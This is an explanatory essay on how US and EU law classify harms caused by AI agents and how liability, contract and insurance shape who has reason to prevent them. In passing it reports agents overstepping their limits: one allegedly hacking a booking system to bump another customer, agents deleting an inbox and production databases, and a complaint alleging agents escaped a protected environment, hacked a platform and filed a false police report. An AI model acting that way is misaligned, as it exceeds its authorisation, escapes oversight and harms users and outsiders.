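# How the legal category assigned to an AI harm shapes who has reason to prevent it

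## How legal categories give people reasons to prevent harm

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and acts on other systems, unlike a simple chatbot, which only produces text. United States law has no general category for the losses that agents cause, so lawyers, judges and insurers fit each loss into a category developed for other kinds of loss. It may count as a product defect, which is a flaw in design, manufacture or warnings for which a maker or seller can be liable. It may count as a professional service error, which is a failure to meet the standard of care that someone owes when doing skilled work for others. Or it may count as a data incident, which is unauthorised access to data, or its disclosure, loss or corruption, as a statute, contract or insurance policy defines it. The category helps determine who pays for the loss, and therefore who has a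 reason to prevent similar losses.

Suppose an accounting firm uses an AI agent on a client's books. Someone tells the agent to delete duplicate invoices, but it also deletes the originals, and the client spends $50,000 rebuilding its records. The client's lawyer can describe these undisputed facts in three ways.

If the lawyer calls the deletion a product defect, the client sues the company that made or sold the software, alleging that it could erase records without asking anyone. The client would usually have to show that a reasonable, safer design was available. It may then find that product law mainly compensates injury and property damage, because a doctrine called the economic loss rule often bars claims for financial loss alone. The seller would seek coverage under its general liability policy, the standard business insurance for claims of bodily injury, property damage and certain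 personal or advertising injuries.

If the same deletion is treated as a professional service error, the complaint is that the accountants let software change a ledger and did not check its work. The defendant is now the accounting firm, which is judged against what a competent accountant would have done. The client can claim its financial loss, and the firm turns to its errors-and-omissions policy, which covers claims that its professional or technology service cost a client money.

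If the case is described as a data incident, it concerns records that the firm held and lost. The deletion counts as a data incident only if the relevant statute, contract or policy covers data lost through a tool that the firm itself had given access. The typical losses are the costs of investigating, restoring records and notifying people. The relevant insurance is the cyber policy, which covers losses from security failures and data breaches, but even that may not pay. Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology*, a law firm's guide, warns that cyber cover usually requires a security incident or a breach of personal data, and that an AI system's erroneous output is ordinarily neither. Bowmans' *AI and insurance* (2026), another law firm's note, adds that an AI system can cause a financial loss while working exactly as its designers intended, with no attacker, human error or conventional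 defect.

### Who can prevent a failure

Several parties could have helped prevent the loss of the invoices. The developer trains the model that the agent runs on, and can train it to stop before taking a step it cannot undo. The vendor, sometimes the same company, builds the agent on that model and sells it. It chooses which tools the agent can call and whether a deletion needs a person's approval. The deployer, here the accounting firm, puts the agent to work and gives it access. It can grant read-only access, test the agent on copies, or keep backups where the agent cannot reach them. The host runs the systems the agent acts on, such as a cloud database, and can delay a mass deletion or keep deleted files for a month. The user instructs the agent, and can word the instruction carefully and read the agent's plan before approving it.

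An outsider is a person who is harmed by an agent but has no contract with its developer, vendor or deployer. Outsiders can usually do very little to prevent the harm. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. The person who lost the place had no say in which agent the man used or what access it had.

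*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that no one in the AI supply chain sees all of it. Even so, some failures are best prevented at a particular point in the chain. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an article on the European Union's AI Act, argues that limiting an agent's capacity to reproduce sensitive training data works more reliably in the model than through overlapping safeguards in every product built on it. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) sort failures by cause. They expect liability to fall mostly on developers and providers when a system is not good enough for its job or pursues goals that conflict with its user's. If a person instructs the system to do harm, they expect that person to be liable.

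The agent cannot be a defendant, because it is not a legal person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in written scenarios where generative AI had contributed to an accidental harm. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI system. After the researchers told them that the system could bear none, participants moved its share to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the relevant responses, depending on how one counts. The participants answered an online survey individually, whereas a real jury hears evidence and deliberates. But if real juries behave in the same way, a deployer will avoid paying for part of a loss that it could have prevented.

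### What tort, contract and insurance law do

Tort law decides when a person who has suffered harm can make someone else pay for it, whether or not the two had an agreement. Its usual rule is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, applies more narrowly, to cases such as abnormally dangerous activities and some product defects. American states differ in how they divide a loss among several wrongdoers. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a $100,000 injury for which the victim is 1% at fault, a rich defendant 1% and a poorer defendant 98%. Under proportionate liability, the rich defendant owes $1,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole $99,000 from the rich defendant. Many states switch from the first rule to the second when a defendant's share of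 the fault reaches 50% or 51%. A wealthy developer with a small share of the fault could therefore owe far more in some states than in others.

Contract law enforces agreements that parties make before anything goes wrong. The two most important clauses here are the liability cap, which limits what one party can owe the other, often to the fees paid in a year, and the indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims of a stated kind. Businesses can use these clauses to place a loss on whoever can best prevent it, or on whoever had less bargaining power. Either way, the agreement binds only the parties who made it. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes, contract allocates loss between deployer and provider but not to the person harmed.

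Insurance law governs which losses an insurer has agreed to cover in return for a premium. Insurers can also reward care. Car insurers offer discounts for safe driving, and Weil and colleagues expect that premiums tied to safety standards could have a similar effect on AI developers. The economist Steven Shavell concludes in *Liability for Accidents* (2005) that liability insurance changes the insured's reasons for care without eliminating them, and that the result depends on whether the insurer can observe the care and set the premium accordingly. If an insurer cannot tell whether the accounting firm tests its backups, it will charge the same premium either way, and the firm will have less reason to test them.

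### How liability creates a reason for care

The best-known statement of how much care the law requires comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke from her moorings in New York harbour after a tug's crew had adjusted her lines. She struck a tanker, whose propeller holed her, and sank with a cargo of flour. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had left the previous afternoon and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Judge Learned Hand, writing the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), said that an owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent when

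B < P × L.

Hand was weighing the carelessness of the claimant, the barge's owner. The owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking because it should have had someone aboard during working hours.

Suppose the accounting firm's agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $50,000 deletion for each client it serves, and a backup beyond the agent's reach would prevent that loss for $600. P × L is $1,000, which is more than $600, so reasonable care requires the backup. If the firm bears the whole loss, it expects to pay $1,000 a year without the backup, so it buys one. If it bears only a tenth of the loss, it expects to pay $100 and doesn't buy the backup, although the danger and the remedy are the same. The backup pays for itself only if a party bears at least 60% of the loss, or $30,000.

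Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, applies the same logic to a company about to launch an agent. The company may skip a safety investment if it expects the resulting claims to cost less. Hand had warned in an earlier case that his variables are almost impossible to quantify, and he gave them no figures in the *Anna C* case. The probability of harm is even harder to judge for agents because, as Li writes from an actuary's perspective in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, their audit trail is thin and their behaviour varies from run to run.

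### The least-cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi asked instead who should make this calculation. *The Costs of Accidents* (Calabresi, 1970) gave accident law the goal of reducing the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them, as far as fairness allows. This directs attention to the least-cost avoider, the party able to prevent a harm at the lowest cost. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) turned the idea into a rule for judges. A court applying the Hand formula must decide whether a precaution was worth its cost. Under the 1972 test, the court decides only which party was in the best position to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. That party bears the loss and decides for itself which precautions are worth taking.

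The least-cost avoider of an agent's mistakes will often be near the top of the supply chain, because one repair there protects many customers. Calabresi and Hirschoff note that a $100 safety device that prevents ten equal accidents costs only $10 per accident. In the accounting example, if the vendor could prevent the deletions with a $60,000 approval step and the agent served 1,000 clients, the step would cost $60 per client, compared with $600 per client for separate backups. Herbosch regards the developer as generally the least-cost avoider, since it controls the training data, design and safeguards and can spread their cost through its prices. He makes an exception for users who understand the risk. For example, a doctor who relies on a diagnostic tool despite knowing its error rate is well placed to prevent the harm.

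Shavell points out that the idea of the least-cost avoider assumes either party can prevent the accident alone, by a single fixed step. Often the best protection against an agent combines an approval step that makes deletions rarer with a backup that limits the damage, so two parties need a reason to act. Parties may also not know which of them is the least-cost avoider. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes the dispute likely to follow a failure, in which the business using the agent blames the developer and the developer replies that the business misconfigured it. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) shows that when the parties cannot foresee how a court will settle such a dispute, they take too little care between them. Each one's care also lowers the other's expected liability, so each is tempted to rely on the other.

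### Negligence and strict liability

Either rule can lead a party to take the right precaution, but they differ in how much of a risky activity they allow. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) established this difference, and a small change to the accounting example illustrates it. If the backup cuts the yearly chance of a deletion from 2% to 0.5% instead of to zero, an expected loss of $250 per client remains even when the firm is careful.

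Under strict liability the firm pays for that remaining loss. Its expected cost per client is $850 with the backup and $1,000 without it, so it buys the backup. Under negligence a careful firm owes nothing, so its expected cost is $600 with the backup and $1,000 without it, and it buys the backup too. Now suppose that using the agent on some client's account saves the firm $700 in wages. Under strict liability the savings are less than the $850 cost, so the firm leaves that account to a person. Under negligence the savings exceed the firm's $600 cost, so it uses the agent and gains $100, while the client bears an expected loss of $250.

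A client who understood the risk could ask for $250 off the fee, and the firm would then face the full cost. Shavell found that negligence works well between sellers and customers when customers judge the risk correctly. Outsiders have no fee to negotiate, so the number of agents in use and the tasks people give them matter most when the agents could harm outsiders.

Strict liability also encourages precautions that a court cannot see. Judges can fault a developer for skipping a test only if they can find out whether it ran the test and decide whether it should have. A strictly liable developer gains from every test worth running, whether or not a court could find out about it. However, people who expect full compensation have less reason to take precautions of their own, such as keeping copies, which is why strict liability often comes with a defence that the victim was careless. American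 law gives people harmed by AI less strict liability than its product rules might suggest. Herbosch explains that most harmful outputs come from training, which courts would usually treat as a matter of design, and design claims commonly depend on whether the product could reasonably have been safer. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful.

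### Parties who cannot pay

This reasoning holds only if the liable party can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a party with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 liability as though it were $30,000, because that is the most it can lose. Such a party takes too little care and enters risky businesses too readily. It also has less reason to insure, because seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses it would never have borne.

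The problem is milder under negligence because a firm that takes due care avoids liability entirely, whereas under strict liability care only lowers the risk of having to pay. For example, an accounting firm with $35,000 could spend $600 on the backup that cuts the risk from 2% to 0.5%. Under strict liability, the backup costs more than the $525 it takes off the firm's expected payment. Under negligence, the firm buys the backup because it removes the entire expected payment of $700.

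Wealthy companies can be in the same position. Dari Mattiacci (2003) notes that a liability cap, or a corporation's limited liability, restricts what a party can lose just as a shortage of assets does. If a vendor with billions of dollars caps its liability to a customer at $10,000, it has the same incentive to avoid harming that customer as a vendor with only $10,000.

### Three kinds of gap

An incentive gap exists when a harm is worth preventing but no one able to prevent it has enough reason to do so. A compensation gap exists when a victim cannot recover the loss from anyone. A coverage gap exists when none of the insured's policies pays for a loss. These gaps need not occur together, and closing one may leave another open, although people often describe them all as holes in the law of AI.

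In the simplest version of the example, $600 prevents the deletion altogether. Suppose the vendor and the accounting firm must each pay half of any loss, and both are insured for it. The client recovers its full $50,000, so there is no compensation gap and no coverage gap. Yet each party expects to pay only $500 a year, so neither will spend $600 by itself. Even an insurer that saw every precaution could offer a discount of at most $500. An incentive gap remains unless the two agree to share the cost.

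A compensation gap can exist on its own when a firm has taken every precaution worth its cost and an accident happens anyway. Calabresi and Hirschoff stress that, under the Hand formula, victims bear the cost of all accidents that are not worth avoiding. A coverage gap exists on its own when a solvent company's insurance policies exclude a loss and the company pays the victim from its own funds. Being uninsured for the loss may even give the company more reason to take care.

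Victims often get no compensation for small harms, which leaves injurers with no reason to prevent them. Shavell gives the example of a $100 harm that is certain to happen without precautions, but 99% less likely if the injurer spends $1 on care. If suing costs the victim $200, the victim won't sue, so the injurer has no reason to spend the dollar. The person who lost a place in the fitness class is in much the same position as this victim.

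### Reasons for care that do not come from liability

Companies also take care to protect their reputations, but this incentive depends on how well customers can tell one seller from another. In Shavell's example, diners know how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning but cannot tell which kitchens are clean, so a restaurant that spends more on hygiene cannot charge more for its meals. Similarly, a vendor whose agent deletes fewer files cannot charge more for it unless buyers can measure the difference.

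Regulation can give companies a reason to prevent harm before any occurs. A regulator can fine a company for breaking a safety rule whether or not an accident follows, so Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa find that fines remove the temptation to rely on the other party's care. But they are describing an ideal regulator that knows what to require and is not captured by industry.

The remaining reason is a party's own loss. Shavell suggests that drivers take care mainly because they fear injury or criminal punishment, and that the prospect of a lawsuit may add little. Deployers often risk harm to themselves too. According to Li, an agent called OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* reports that a coding agent erased the production databases of the software company PocketOS in April 2026.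 A deployer that could lose its own records has good reason to keep backups, with or without the prospect of a lawsuit. The developer and the vendor have no such reason to prevent the deployer's loss unless they bear some of it through liability, a contract or lost business.

The table sets out the usual position under each category; statutes and contracts can change every entry.

| Category | Typical defendant | Test | Recoverable losses |
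|---|---|---|---|
| Product defect | Developer or vendor | Was there a flaw in design, manufacture or warnings? For design, could the product reasonably have been safer? | Injury and damage to other property; usually not pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury or property damage |
| Professional service error | Deployer that serves a client | Did the work meet the standard of a competent practitioner? | The client's financial loss, up to any liability cap |
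| Data incident | Business that held the data | Does the event fit the definition in the statute or contract, and did the business meet its duties to protect the data? | Costs of investigation, restoration and notification, plus any damages that the statute or contract allows |

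## When an agent's failure counts as a product defect

Product liability requires the makers and sellers of a defective product to pay for certain harms that the defect causes. In the United States it is mostly state law, which judges developed case by case. Someone suing under it over an AI agent's failure must show that the agent is a product, that it had a defect, and that the defect caused a kind of loss that product law compensates. Lawyers have argued most about whether software is a product, but when an agent destroys a business's records or wastes its money, the requirement about the kind of loss is usually harder to meet.

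### The three kinds of defect

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, sorted defects into three kinds in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). Courts often follow the Restatement, though it is not itself law.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a crack in one bottle out of thousands. The maker is liable even if it took every possible care. In the accounting firm example, the agent deleted the original invoices along with the duplicates without asking anyone. If the vendor had designed the agent to ask before deleting, and a corrupted installation at this one firm had removed that step, the client would have a good claim. Usually, however, every customer runs the same software, which asks most of the time but occasionally does not. Although the client could argue that each lapse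 departs from the vendor's specification, a court would more likely blame the design, because the copy that deleted the invoices was identical to every other copy and had not changed since the day before.

A design defect is a flaw that every copy of a product shares. Courts use two tests to identify one, and California judges use both, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The client can argue that anyone who asks an agent to remove duplicates expects the originals to survive. But the test works best for failures that people can judge from everyday experience, and jurors may not know what accounting agents normally do. The vendor's advertising will also matter, because a vendor that promised unsupervised bookkeeping can hardly argue that customers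 expected to check every deletion.

Under the other test, the court weighs the design's benefits against its risks, and considers whether a safer alternative was feasible and what it would have cost. The Restatement requires the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. In California, by contrast, the claimant only has to show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

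In the earlier example, deletions cost each client an expected $1,000 a year and an approval step costs the vendor $60 per client. Those figures left out the staff time spent on approvals. If the agent asks only before permanent deletions, perhaps 200 times a year at $1 of staff time each, the total cost is $260. That alternative looks reasonable even if hurried staff approve half of the bad deletions, because it still prevents $500 in expected losses. If the agent asks before every change to the ledger, perhaps 5,000 times a year, the total is $5,060, and the alternative fails because it costs more than the losses it could prevent. The client therefore needs to propose a narrow safeguard and show that it would have caught the deletion in dispute.

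The client also has to decide which part of the agent to call defective. A claim that the developer should have trained the model to be more cautious requires evidence that different training would have worked. Such evidence is hard to supply because, as the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes, a language model's specific outputs do not trace back to specific programming. An approval step, a limit on permissions or a recycle bin is ordinary software, and an expert can show the court a working version. Design claims are therefore likely to put more pressure on vendors, who build these controls, than on developers.

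A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable danger. The client would argue that the vendor never warned it that the agent could erase records without approval. It would also have to show that a warning would have changed the outcome, for instance because the accountants would have kept a backup. Warnings cost almost nothing, so a vendor may prefer them to a redesign. Under the Restatement, however, a warning does not excuse a design that the maker could reasonably have made safer. Epstein Becker Green, a law firm, notes that warning claims, like design claims, can depend on whether the company acted reasonably.

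### Why software did not look like a product

Judges built product liability for factory goods. As SCOCAblog recounts, mass production put wholesalers and advertising between makers and buyers. Buyers could no longer judge what they bought, often had no contract with the maker, and struggled to prove what had gone wrong in a long production process. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued from the 1940s that manufacturers should bear the loss, because they could foresee hazards and insure against them. Services stayed outside the doctrine because a customer usually deals directly with the provider, who fits the work to the customer's needs.

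Much early software looked like a service in this sense, because programmers wrote it for a single customer. Courts were also reluctant to impose strict liability for information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had become seriously ill after eating wild mushrooms they picked using an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, though it accepted that a navigational chart could be one and that software might be. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) cites a 2002 decision about the video game *Mortal Kombat*, which a mother said had inspired a player to stab her son. The court did not treat the game as a product, because the alleged harm came from its expressive ideas.

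Section 19 of the Restatement reflects this history. It defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, count when people distribute and use them in a sufficiently similar way. Services never count, even commercial ones. Software has to qualify by analogy, and judges disagree about the analogy. (Contract law has its own dispute over whether software is a good or a service, with different consequences.)

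The disagreement is clearest in cases about apps. According to SCOCAblog, two California courts treated Uber's app as mainly a transport service, while a federal court applying the same state's law called it a product. In *Neville v. Snap*, a case about children who died after buying fentanyl through Snapchat, the judge rejected the choice between product and service as a "false dichotomy" and let the claims proceed. Agents have features of both. A vendor supplies the same software to thousands of customers it never meets, which resembles mass production. But it often runs the agent on its own servers, changes it frequently and lets it adapt to each customer's files, which resembles a continuing service. Some legislators have proposed settling the question by declaring AI systems to be products.

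### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The leading American ruling on AI as a product came in a lawsuit that Megan Garcia filed in October 2024 against Character Technologies, its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after exchanging intimate messages with a chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character on Character Technologies' app, Character.AI. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech, and that product liability doesn't cover services or intangible content.

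On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida, let the product claims continue. Because the defendants had moved to dismiss the case, she took Garcia's allegations as true and decided only whether they could support a claim. She held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to the order as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

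This distinction could help the victims of agents. An agent that deletes invoices acts on someone's files, so a complaint that it lacked an approval step is not about an idea. An agent that writes bad tax advice is closer to the mushroom book. The National Law Review expects AI companies to raise another defence, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for publishing other people's content. That defence is weaker when an agent deletes a customer's ledger, because deleting is not publishing.

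Judge Conway also allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component. According to Rinkerman, a component maker can be liable if the component is itself defective and causes the harm, or if the maker takes a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration makes that product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to Character.AI and had substantially helped to integrate its models. The same reasoning could make a developer liable for an agent that another company sells. A developer that only rents out access to a general model, and takes no part in designing the agent, would be harder to hold liable unless the model itself was defective.

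The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so the case never produced a verdict. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* cites the 2025 order as evidence that courts are increasingly willing to treat AI as a product. That is a fair reading of one judge's reasoning, but nobody had to prove that the app was defective, and a trial court's preliminary ruling binds no other court.

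### What the K.G.M. jury decided

A Los Angeles jury reached a verdict on software design on 25 March 2026. The claimant, called K.G.M. in court papers, had used social media compulsively as a small child and blamed Instagram and YouTube for her depression and anxiety. Jurors awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

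The verdict against Meta rested on negligence, although Epstein Becker Green describes it as a jury applying product liability logic. Judge Carolyn Kuhl had dismissed the product liability claims years before, reasoning that the platforms were not tangible and adapted to each user. In a passage that SCOCAblog quotes, she wrote that product law fit them poorly. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) therefore contains no question about strict liability. Jurors found that Meta was negligent in the design or operation of Instagram, that it knew or should have known of the danger to minors, and that a reasonable platform designer would have warned of it.

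In a separate federal proceeding, the judge took a different approach, asking whether each disputed function resembled a product and declining to classify whole platforms. The first test trial might have shown how a jury would handle that approach, but the case ended days before the trial was due to start in June, according to Hollingsworth LLP (2026), a defence law firm.

SCOCAblog argues that Judge Kuhl was wrong, and that without strict liability social media companies would have no incentive to make their platforms less addictive. The verdict undercuts the second claim, because negligence law produced a $6 million award without anyone calling Instagram a product. The sum is trivial for Meta, but thousands of similar claims are pending. Judge Kuhl refused a new trial in June 2026, but Fortune reported in July that both companies were appealing the verdict.

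An AI agent's vendor may be liable for a careless design even if a court does not treat its software as a product. The victim would then have to prove carelessness to win, which a product defect claim might not require.

### The ChatGPT cases

The next important ruling on this question may come from San Francisco, where a judge in February 2026 coordinated twelve California lawsuits against OpenAI so that one court could manage them together. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) gives them the collective title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". The claimants say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves, and that OpenAI released it without adequate safety testing.

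Other claimants have pleaded the consumer expectations test directly. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, for example, the claimants allege that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The National Law Review reports that OpenAI's filings in the coordinated cases describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service". If the court accepts that description, the strict liability claims could fail while the negligence claims survive, as they did in K.G.M.'s case. The question was still open in May 2026, and the court appears not to have ruled on it by early December.

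Product claims are also spreading to victims who never used the chatbot. In May 2026 Vandana Joshi sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court over the death of Tiru Chabba in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Joshi alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and cites OpenAI's own references to ChatGPT as a product. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's position that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting. Some claimants use other areas of law. Nippon Life is suing OpenAI over legal help that ChatGPT gave a litigant, and accuses the company of practising law without a licence.

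### The economic loss rule

Deaths and psychiatric injuries are at the centre of these chatbot cases, so the claimants have no trouble showing a kind of harm that product law compensates. A business whose agent has deleted its records is in a different position. American courts generally apply the economic loss rule to a product claim in this order:

1. If the defect injured a person, the victim can sue in tort. Lost wages and other financial consequences of the injury count too.
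2. If the defect damaged property other than the product itself, the owner can also sue in tort, again including the financial consequences.
3. If the defect harmed only the product, or caused only lost profits, wasted spending or extra work, tort law usually gives nothing. The buyer must rely on its contract.

The US Supreme Court gave the best-known reasons in *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986). Defective turbines on oil tankers had damaged only themselves, and the companies that had chartered the ships sued for repair costs and lost income. The court rejected their claims. It reasoned that warranties exist to cover products that fail to do their job, and that a commercial buyer can bargain for a better warranty, pay a lower price without one, or buy insurance. The court also feared that makers would otherwise owe unpredictable sums to everyone whose business depended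 on the product. It was deciding a maritime case, but most states follow a similar rule.

The claim then depends largely on what counts as other property. In *Saratoga Fishing Co. v. J.M. Martinac & Co.* (1997), a fishing boat caught fire and sank because of a defective hydraulic system. The Supreme Court allowed the owner to claim for a skiff and a net that the boat's first user had added, because they were not part of the product the maker had sold. By that logic, the client's invoices are also other property, because the vendor never sold them. But in tort law, property damage has traditionally meant physical damage to physical things, and deleting a file leaves the disk intact. In *Transport Corporation of America v. IBM* (1994), a federal appeals court applied Minnesota law to the claim of a trucking company that had lost business after a disk drive failed. The court rejected the company's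 argument that the failure had damaged other property, and barred the claim. Another court might allow a claim for deleted records, but a client with $50,000 at stake cannot count on that.

If an agent orders $50,000 of the wrong stock or sends a payment to the wrong supplier, the loss is clearly just financial. Suing the vendor for negligence instead of strict liability does not help, because the rule applies to both kinds of claim.

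The rule is harder to justify when applied to outsiders, who had no contract in which to bargain. After a 2015 gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes, local businesses sued the gas company over lost customers. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected their claims because it saw no workable line between the businesses that should recover and the many others that a large accident affects. The person who lost a place in a fitness class to someone else's agent would face the same objection, as well as the cost of suing.

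Exceptions to the rule vary by state. A vendor that lied about its agent, for example by advertising an approval step that did not exist, may be liable for fraud. Courts also make exceptions for some special relationships. In *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (1979), the California Supreme Court allowed a restaurant to sue a builder whose delays had cost it business, although the builder's contract was with the landlord. The work was meant to benefit that particular restaurant, and the builder could easily foresee the loss. This exception might cover a vendor that customises an agent for one named client of an accounting firm, but probably not one that sells the same agent to thousands of firms. Professionals can also owe their clients a duty to avoid financial loss, which is the main reason to treat an agent's mistake as an error in a professional service.

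A claimant could therefore win the argument that has dominated the chatbot cases, prove that an agent is a defective product, and still recover nothing. The largest recent lawsuit about the behaviour of agents relies on California's unfair competition law rather than product liability. Four organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed it in San Francisco in November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly protected environment in July and hacked another company's platform. It also lists intrusions into an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. As the complaint describes them, none of these incidents physically injured anyone or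 broke any equipment. The claimants seek an injunction, and the unfair competition law does not provide damages. If they win, the companies may have to change how they run agents, but the case will not compensate the owners of the systems that the agents entered.

### The European Union's directive

The EU settled the dispute over software by legislation. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes software a product and its manufacturer liable without proof of fault. The recitals, which explain the articles, add that this includes software customers use through the cloud, and that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Information is still not a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (9 December before a correction in May 2026). An agent first sold in 2025 stays under the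 1985 rules unless an update or its own continued learning later modifies it substantially.

Several companies can be liable for the same agent. The vendor is liable for the whole product, and the developer is liable for a defective model that the vendor built into it. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim compensation from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A company becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies an agent outside the original manufacturer's control and then sells it or puts it into service. This could apply to a deployer that retrains an agent for a riskier purpose. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a vendor that builds such software into a commercial agent is liable for the software's defects.

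Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, an agent is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, and warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe.

Imagine that someone asks an agent to tidy a home computer and it erases ten years of family photographs. The owner must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes each step easier:

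- If the owner presents a plausible case, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs. If the vendor fails to do so, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
- The court presumes the same if the agent breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the owner needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The recitals give AI as an example, and do not require a claimant to explain how the system works.

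The vendor can rebut each presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge, though member states may restrict this defence. It cannot rely on a clause that excludes or caps its liability to the victim. It also owes no less when a third party contributed to the harm, so a vendor whose defective agent obeys a hacker's hidden instructions remains liable in full.

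All these advantages belong to natural persons, who can claim under the directive only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. A freelance designer who keeps family photographs and client files on one laptop could claim for the laptop and the photographs, but not for the client files. If a free backup of the photographs exists, the designer may have no financial loss to claim for them. Data leaks, invasions of privacy and pure economic loss do not trigger liability under the directive, although other laws may cover them.

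The table compares the likely results of some agent failures under American product liability law and the directive, assuming the claimant can prove a defect.

| What the agent does | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Misdirects a warehouse robot, which injures a worker | Recoverable | Recoverable |
| Overheats and ruins a factory's machine | Recoverable as damage to other property | Excluded, because the machine is used only for work |
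| Erases a person's only copy of family photographs | Uncertain, because no physical object is damaged | Recoverable, including the cost of restoring them |
| Erases a company's customer records | Uncertain and often barred | Excluded |
| Orders the wrong stock for a shop | Barred unless an exception applies | Excluded |

The directive therefore protects consumers who lose data more than American law does, but it protects businesses that lose machinery less. Both provide little protection for a business that loses its records.

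### Who gains a reason to act

Product liability gives vendors the clearest reason to prevent harm when their agents control vehicles, machines or medical equipment, or hold long conversations with vulnerable people. Mistakes by these agents can injure people, and a single design may expose the vendor to thousands of claims. Developers have the same reason when their model is the defective component or when they help build the agent. In the EU, vendors of consumer agents now also have a reason to protect personal files.

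Deployers are mostly not liable under American product law. An accounting firm that uses an agent sells accountancy, so the law seldom treats it as a seller of the software, even if it was careless in granting the agent access. The host of a database that the agent erases is in a similar position unless the host's own software was defective.

The vendor of an ordinary office agent has the least reason to prevent harm, relative to how much it could prevent. In the accounting example, the narrow approval step costs $60 per client to build and $200 in staff time, and could prevent up to $1,000 a year in expected losses. If the economic loss rule bars the client's claim, the vendor saves nothing in product liability by adding that step. It may still add one if customers demand it in their contracts or choose safer agents. An approval step built to protect European consumers' family photographs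 could also protect business customers' invoices, but only while the vendor sells both groups the same agent with the step switched on.

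## When it counts as an error in a professional service

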